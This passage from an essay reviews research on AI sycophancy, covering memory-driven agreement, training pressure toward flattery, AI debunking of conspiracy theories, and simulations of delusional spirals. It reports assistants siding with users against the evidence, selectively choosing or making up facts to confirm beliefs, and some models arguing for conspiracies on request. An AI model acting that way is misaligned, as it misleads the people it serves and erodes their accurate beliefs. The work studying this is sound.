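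Memory could also correct the model. When the user had been right and the model would have been wrong, the notes led it to the right answer on 38% to 43% of the science questions and 72% to 87% of the moral ones. So the models tended to follow whatever the notes attributed to the user, whether it was right or wrong.

In the moral questions, unlike the science questions, the simulated user puts forward a moral norm, which is a standard for judging actions. A model that reads only the norm may take it as the test the user wants applied, and then give the result as its own answer. The model would then be adopting the user's standard without saying so, although that standard is moral, not evidential. MIST can't show whether this happened or whether the models just agreed with the user.

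In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) also found that memory made models more sycophantic. They used long dialogue histories from 20 users to write 1,700 test questions, including 400 about sycophancy. Some of those 400 contain factual errors related to the user's interests, and others prompt the model to side with the user in a dispute or confirm an event that never happened. On the questions with factual errors, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 81.0 out of 100 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it.

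Hu and colleagues attributed part of the problem to how models use the notes. On average, the models gave each word of retrieved memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the user's question. Attention here measures how strongly one part of the text influences how the model processes another. The result is consistent with the notes causing the errors but doesn't prove that they did. The memory systems also retrieved notes when none were relevant.

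### Why the factual results differ

At face value, these studies conflict on whether personal information harms factual answers. Kelley and Riedl found no systematic effect, MIST found a small one, and OP-Bench found a large one.

| Study | Personal information | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Riedl | A random persona | Multiple choice, with the user backing a wrong option | No systematic effect from the persona |
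| Bensal and colleagues | Notes on an earlier misconception | Multiple choice, with no opinion in the question | GPT-5.2 switched on 2.6% to 3.7% of science questions, up from 1.1% with the full conversation |
| Hu and colleagues | Notes on the user's life and interests | Open-ended, with an error related to those interests | GPT-4o mini's resistance score roughly halved |

The question format probably explains much of the difference. On a multiple-choice question, the model either picks the user's option or doesn't, but an open-ended answer can go along with an error in smaller ways, such as ignoring it or praising the thought behind it. Hu and colleagues also wrote their errors to fit the user, so the notes and the error pointed in the same direction. And GPT-4o mini is much older and smaller than GPT-5.2.

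None of the teams tested these explanations against each other. If they are right, adapting to the user is relatively risky for a question like "Is it known that this supplement works?" Ruth wants a sentence or two rather than a letter, her profile will often fit her opinion, and "known" is vague enough that a model can stretch it without saying anything plainly false.

### Pressure from training

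Developers train assistants partly on people's preferences. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that this model scores highly. If people favour answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. Its Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the rule hadn't been enough to prevent the problem.

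Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found that the preference for agreement is weaker than this history suggests. They graded answers from three large collections of human preferences. The effect was strongest in Anthropic's collection, where people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In the collection with the weakest effect, the difference was 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, which is a good reason to prefer agreement.

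There were exceptions. When users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to represent people with diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The researchers didn't train any models on these data, so they don't know how much training would magnify a small preference.

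The researchers also trained models using feedback from an AI judge that scores answers against written criteria. Claude Opus wrote criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony without any mention of sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded it anyway. Those for putting the user first favoured answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". The researchers then trained small Llama models to satisfy either the criteria for a value or criteria for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models trained on the values and 36.9% in models trained on their opposites. The rate was higher for the value than for its opposite in all 20 pairs, but the researchers had picked those values because they expected this result. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

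The criterion about the user's authority resembles the argument from autonomy for adopting a user's standard. Ruth is the authority on how much a wasted purchase would bother her, but not on whether the supplement works. To train an assistant to respect her threshold, a developer would need criteria that distinguish these two questions and would have to check that the judge applied them correctly.

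### How users rate agreement

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked at what users think of assistants that agree more or less. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions:

- an objective version, which put accuracy ahead of agreement but was told to stay respectful
- a baseline version with no special instructions
- a mildly sycophantic version, which could still raise gentle concerns
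- a strongly sycophantic version, which put agreement ahead of accuracy

All four versions were about equally accurate without pressure from a user. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the two sycophantic versions 44.7% and 8.7%.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard. They rated the objective version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. But people didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. In a separate study of 198 people who used the assistant for feedback on emails they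 had written, the four versions led to final drafts of about the same quality.

So users' approval of an ordinary assistant fell when it was made less sycophantic but didn't rise when it was made more sycophantic. One reason may be that the baseline was already very agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. A company that chose between versions by user ratings would therefore have little reason to make its assistant more sycophantic, but it would have a reason to leave it as it was.

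Naveed and Fain's findings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and accuracy was measured in a different task. The findings also don't show whether people disliked being disagreed with or disliked how the objective version did it. If they disliked the manner, a developer could combine a kinder tone with the same verdicts, as Kelley and Riedl found in the moral disputes. If they disliked the disagreement itself, telling Omar that his belief about cheese fails his own test will be unpopular however kindly the assistant puts it, especially because it also implies that he has been inconsistent.

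### How to test standards separately

An experiment on standards would need all four users from the table about cheese. Suppose researchers choose 100 claims that rest only on stories and ask an assistant about each one as each kind of user. These are invented results for how many it calls known:

| | User believes the claim | User doubts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts stories | 95 | 60 |
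| User accepts only trials | 40 | 5 |

The assistant responds to users' beliefs as well as their standards. In the full table, changing the standard while the belief stays the same makes an average difference of 55 claims, and changing the belief while the standard stays the same makes an average difference of 35. If the assistant only adopted standards, belief would make no difference. Instead, it tells Omar that 40 of his favourite claims are known, although none of them passes his test. A developer who compared only people like Ruth and Omar would miss this, because they would see 95 and 5 and the assistant would seem to follow each user's standard almost perfectly.

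The researchers should also ask the assistant for its credence each time. If Omar's belief raises the credence, the assistant has changed its view of the evidence. If the credence stays the same and only the word "known" changes, the assistant has misapplied his standard to reach a verdict he would like. An assistant that follows the middle position and reports its own estimate to every user would make a shift in credence easier to catch, because users could compare the numbers.

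Existing results give some reason to expect a user's beliefs to affect a model's answers. Models answered exam questions less accurately when the user stated an opinion, and a well-fitting user profile made all 14 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' models more agreeable. But the effect was close to zero in Claude 4.6 Opus, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with real memory profiles. Adapting to users therefore often leads to agreeing with them, but not always.

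Developers could also have the assistant judge the evidence without seeing the user's profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could detect sycophancy by comparing its answer with the one it gives without any context, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correcting facts. An assistant could combine these ideas by using a separate session, with no information about Ruth, to estimate the chance that the supplement works, and only then comparing the estimate with her standard.

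The separate session would still need any evidence Ruth had supplied. When she writes "My friend slept better on this, so I know it works", the session should receive the report of her friend's improvement but not Ruth's confidence. Some system has to separate the two, and the memory systems in MIST often did a similar job badly, keeping what the user believed and losing the reasons to doubt it.

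## What adapted answers do to users' beliefs

People who want assistants to adopt users' standards expect this to help users learn, because evidence that Ruth doesn't accept can't change her mind. Critics expect adapted answers to make her surer of what she already believes. To find out who is right, we need to know how an assistant's answers affect people's beliefs.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

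The most encouraging results come from people who believe conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied more than 2,000 of them in the United States. Each person described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, then rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their evidence and rating and told to change their mind. The others talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. The conversations had three rounds and averaged about eight minutes.

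In the first of two experiments, confidence fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the confidence scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. When the researchers contacted people from that experiment again after ten days and after two months, their confidence had barely changed since the conversation. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims the model had made in a sample of conversations and found 127 true and one misleading.

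Most participants still leaned towards their conspiracy theory after talking to the chatbot. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the longings that drew them to the theory are still there. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves you hungry.

Costello and colleagues think earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories failed because people often believe the same theory for different reasons. One person may think NASA faked the Moon landings because the flag seems to flutter, and another because the photographs show no stars. A general article about the Apollo programme might address neither point, but the model could respond to whichever one the believer raised.

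The model adapted its choice of evidence to each person without lowering its standard. If it had weighed evidence as the believers did, it would have found the fluttering flag as convincing as they did. So the experiments support addressing people's own reasons, but not judging the claim by the weight people give those reasons.

The researchers had also decided in advance what the model should argue, whereas an ordinary assistant has to work out whether the user is right. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the comparison group, but there were so few cases that the 95% interval runs from −39 to +52. We therefore can't tell whether the model would have talked people out of true beliefs.

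### Which part of the conversation works

To find out why the conversations worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time. These are some of the results from their first experiment, which had 1,290 participants:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
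| The AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the original. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other versions may be somewhat better or worse than they look.

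In the version without evidence, the AI's first messages contained far fewer facts than in the original and far more stories, metaphors and examples, many of which weren't evidence about the theory. An analogy about trust, for example, gives someone who believes the Moon landings were faked no reason to think they were real. This version also lacked the original's counterarguments and most of its sources, so the experiment doesn't show how well a relevant true story would have worked.

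A second experiment, with 903 participants, tested whether the effect required a conversation. A single message written for each believer lowered confidence by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else. The effect also does not seem to depend on people's respect for machines. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 participants in which the effect appeared even when people thought they were talking to a human.

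All of these versions still fitted the answer to the believer's own reasons. The closest test of removing that fit followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when some people suspected that he had staged it and others that it was an inside job. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) compared AI conversations with a chat about something irrelevant and a fact sheet that was the same for everyone. Confidence in the conspiracies was 0.38 standard deviations lower after the AI conversations than after the two alternatives combined. This figure doesn't isolate the comparison with the fact sheet, and a five-turn conversation differs from a fact sheet in more ways than its fit to the reader.

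About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants how open they were to evidence against their beliefs, a trait close to a personal standard of evidence. The conversations had lowered confidence more among open-minded people, by about 3.7 points for each standard deviation of openness, but they still lowered it by 12.2 points among people one standard deviation below the average. The conversations may have affected how open-minded people said they were, although scores were about the same in both groups. If the result is right, an assistant can persuade people who are less open to contrary evidence without lowering its own standard.

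### When stories persuade more than statistics

Ruth's question is about her own sleep, and people may treat evidence about their own health differently from evidence about the Moon landings. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined the results of 61 papers that compared anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally involved, as with a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally. Statistics had more influence for milder threats, subjects other than health, and problems that affected someone else.

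So an assistant might be more likely to change Ruth's mind about a supplement with a story than with a trial, even though facts worked better on conspiracy theories. However, the meta-analysis measured how much each kind of evidence influenced people, not whether it influenced them by the right amount. If one friend's story changes Ruth's mind more than a large trial does, giving her more stories will persuade her without making her better informed.

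The assistant can use stories without giving them extra weight by choosing ones that illustrate the statistics. Suppose a trial finds that 45 in 100 people sleep better with the supplement and 40 in 100 without it. The assistant could describe one user who improved and one who didn't, then explain that about 40 of the 45 who improved would probably have improved without the supplement. This gives Ruth the kind of evidence she responds to and shows her why her friend's good week isn't surprising.

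### How a mistaken weight adds up

If the assistant instead adopted Ruth's ratio of 3 per story, three independent stories about people who slept better would raise a credence of 0.10 in the supplement to 0.75. At the assistant's own ratio of 1.2, the same stories would raise it to 0.16.

An assistant that used its own ratio would tell Ruth that there was a 16% chance the supplement worked, and she might ask why its figure was so much lower than hers. If it used her ratio, it would agree with her figure of 75%, and she would have no reason to look for a mistake.

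Excessive doubt can do similar damage. Suppose a user who distrusts drug companies asks about a new sleeping pill that he thinks has an even chance of working. A good trial then reports a benefit, with a likelihood ratio of 20, which should raise his credence from 0.50 to 0.95. If he discounts the ratio to 1.5, his credence rises only to 0.60, and he would need eight such trials to get past 0.95.

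His discount might be justified if he has good reason to distrust the trial. A ratio of 20 could mean that such a trial reports a benefit 80% of the time if the pill works and 4% of the time if it doesn't. To bring this ratio down to 1.5, he would have to believe that about 60% of such trials report a benefit whether or not the pill works. An assistant could compare that 60% with what researchers have found about industry-funded trials, and tell him if it is much too high. If the assistant adopted his ratio, it would accept his implied claim about drug companies without examining it.

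When a user gives evidence the wrong weight, more honest evidence can make the error worse instead of correcting it. Ruth got her ratio of 3 by assuming that 60 in 100 people sleep better if the supplement works and 20 in 100 if it doesn't. Suppose the supplement does nothing, but 40 in 100 people sleep better anyway. The assistant gives her 100 stories from randomly chosen users, and 40 are successes.

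Ruth's ratios are 3 for a success and 0.5 for a failure, so these stories raise her credence from 0.10 to about 0.54. The stories are accurate and representative, but she misreads them because she thinks 20 in 100 people recover without help, when the true figure is 40. With the true figure, the ratios would be 1.5 and 0.67, and the same stories would lower her credence almost to 0.

Real people may not update their beliefs as mechanically as these calculations assume. Many would probably lose interest after a dozen stories, or notice that most of the users hadn't improved. The assistant could help by pointing that out.

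### When the evidence depends on the user's guess

So far, Ruth's mistake has been in how she weighs evidence. An assistant can also mislead someone who weighs evidence correctly, if it picks evidence to suit what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this happens and tests it on 557 people with a puzzle based on one the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960.

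Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The real rule was that all three numbers must be even, but it is natural to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, they guessed again, and it showed them one more. They rated their confidence after each guess. The researchers varied how the model chose its sequences:

| How the AI chose the next sequence | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
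|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The model behaved by default much as it did when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. In both cases people became more confident, and more than 90% of them were wrong. In a fifth version, the researchers told the model to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8% of people found the rule.

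Suppose someone guesses that a rule is "goes up by two" and the AI then shows them 8-10-12. If the AI had picked the sequence at random from those that fit the real rule, it would be good evidence for the guess over "all even", because "goes up by two" allows far fewer sequences and so makes this one more probable. But if the AI picked 8-10-12 because of the guess, it would have shown the same sequence whichever rule was right. The true likelihood ratio is then 1, so the person should learn nothing from the sequence about which rule is right.

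Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. They consider a large group of people who reason perfectly, except that they don't realise the AI chooses examples to fit their guesses. On average, the examples don't change how many people favour each hypothesis, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each person who keeps getting examples that fit their guess becomes more certain of it. The proof doesn't assume that anyone is stubborn or wants to be right.

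The experiment has some weaknesses. It was a short puzzle with nothing at stake, and the researchers measured confidence only during the game. Of the people who saw random sequences, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sequences that fitted their guess. More people found the rule when the sequences contradicted their guess than when the sequences confirmed it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

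An assistant could adopt Ruth's standard and avoid this problem. If she accepts stories as evidence, it can look for stories from people who slept badly after taking the supplement as well as from those who slept well. The problem arises if the assistant notices that she likes the supplement and searches only for success stories.

### How a conversation can spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examine what the same mechanism could do over a long conversation. They wanted to explain why some people became almost certain of outlandish ideas after talking to a chatbot for days or weeks. One accountant, for example, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

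In their simulation, a user is trying to decide between a true claim and a false one and starts with a credence of 0.50 in each. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two claims as her opinion. The more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
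3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if it has to.
4. The user updates her credence correctly, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of the claim it supports. Each report is weak evidence, but a user who has seen 12 more reports for the false claim than against it will be more than 99% sure that the claim is true.

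The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Users very rarely became 99% sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten led significantly more users to become that sure than an impartial one did.

Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a truthful sycophant can still choose which of two facts to share. If the user has just stated the false claim, the chatbot can give her a real fact in favour of it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), although only 40% of the facts support it.

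Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. She was much less likely to spiral, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot could still deceive her. A chatbot that flattered her in most rounds was easier to catch, so the risk eventually fell as sycophancy rose. A chatbot that selected true facts did this user more harm than one that made up false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

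These rates aren't predictions about real users. The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas Ruth can ask a doctor or stop taking the supplement for a week. She may also reason less well than the simulated user, which would make her more vulnerable. The simulation does show that accurate facts and good reasoning aren't enough to prevent a spiral if the chatbot chooses facts based on what the user has just said. An assistant with a fixed standard of evidence could therefore still cause one.

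### Agreement about personal conflicts

Experiments on advice show that agreement also affects how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI's response. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. In both, the AI either took the person's side or didn't.

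| Effect of an AI that took the person's side | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which resembles the selection of evidence in the simulations.

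These experiments concern interpersonal conduct, where there is often no fact to check. They show that agreement can make people surer of themselves, but they do not show that it gives people false beliefs about supplements. In the imagined disputes, the comparison AI took the outsiders' view, so part of the difference may be due to its criticism making people less confident. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison for measuring the effect of agreement, a neutral AI that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

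People trust an assistant more when it takes their side in a dispute. So if Ruth trusted an assistant more after it adopted her standard of evidence, that wouldn't show that it was informing her well.

### Satisfying a demand for more evidence

Omar can be swayed too, even though he asks for evidence instead of reassurance. An assistant can respond by making many claims, which is persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that models generally changed people's attitudes on political issues more when they made more claims. It also reports that the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

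*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage over expert human persuaders, and that the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited how much the AI could write. But in the debunking experiments, the short answers contained about a third fewer claims than the original ones and worked at least as well.

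Models can also use apparent evidence to argue for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure of. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

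The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but its arguments for them raised belief by 4.6 points instead of about 12, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Even in the quarter of these conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by about 5 points. As in the simulations, the model could mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

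Some newer models were much harder to misuse than others. GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for a conspiracy or argued against it, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as the researchers asked and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

Giving a user more evidence can mislead them even when every item is true. Suppose Omar has a credence of 0.10 in a claim and asks for more support, and the assistant finds five news reports of the same trial. If the trial has a likelihood ratio of 4, it should raise his credence to 0.31. If he treats the reports as five separate trials, the combined ratio is 4⁵, or 1,024, and his credence rises to 0.99. To apply a strict standard properly, the assistant has to tell him how many independent sources it found, even if that makes the answer look less impressive.

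### An experiment that would test the question directly

None of these experiments gave users assistants with different standards of evidence. Batista and Griffiths came closest, because they randomly assigned people to different versions of an assistant and measured both accuracy and confidence. But they varied which examples people saw, and they didn't contact anyone again.

A direct test would randomly assign users to three kinds of assistant. Suppose Ruth has said that 80% confidence is enough for her, and the assistant has a credence of 0.85:

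| Version | What Ruth hears |
|---|---|
| Adopted standard | "This is known." |
| Fixed standard, with a threshold of 0.90 | "This isn't known." |
| Stated standard | "I'm about 85% sure. That meets the test you set, though I wouldn't call it known." |

All three versions would use the same model and show the same evidence. Because the third version gives a probability and the others don't, the researchers would also need a fixed version that gives one. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people had benefited from the probability or from the comparison with their own standard. They should also test adopted thresholds and adopted weights separately.

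Before the experiment, the researchers would ask participants what standard of evidence they hold and what they believe about each claim. They would again need some people, like Omar, whose beliefs don't meet their own standard. The claims would need known answers that most participants hadn't heard. They should include true claims with few striking stories behind them and false claims with many.

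The researchers would then measure three things immediately afterwards and again two months later:

- accuracy, from how far each person's credence is from the truth
- calibration, from whether about 80% of the claims people give a credence of 0.80 turn out to be true
- trust, from how often people follow the assistant when it is right and when it is wrong

A trust rating wouldn't be enough, because it could rise for the reasons Cheng and colleagues found. The researchers could also ask participants to explain a claim to someone else, to see whether they shorten "known by your standard" to "known".

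If the communication argument is right, people with unusual standards should have more accurate beliefs after using an assistant that adopts their standard than after using one with a fixed standard. If the critics are right, these users should be more confident but no more accurate. The difference may be small, and confidence after the debunking conversations varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much variation, an experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for people's starting beliefs.

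They would also have to decide when to correct any false beliefs the assistants had caused. Costello and colleagues corrected the AI's false claims right after the conversation, and belief in the conspiracy theories fell below its starting level. A two-month follow-up would delay that correction, so nobody should be likely to act on the claims. That rules out questions like Ruth's about what to take for insomnia.
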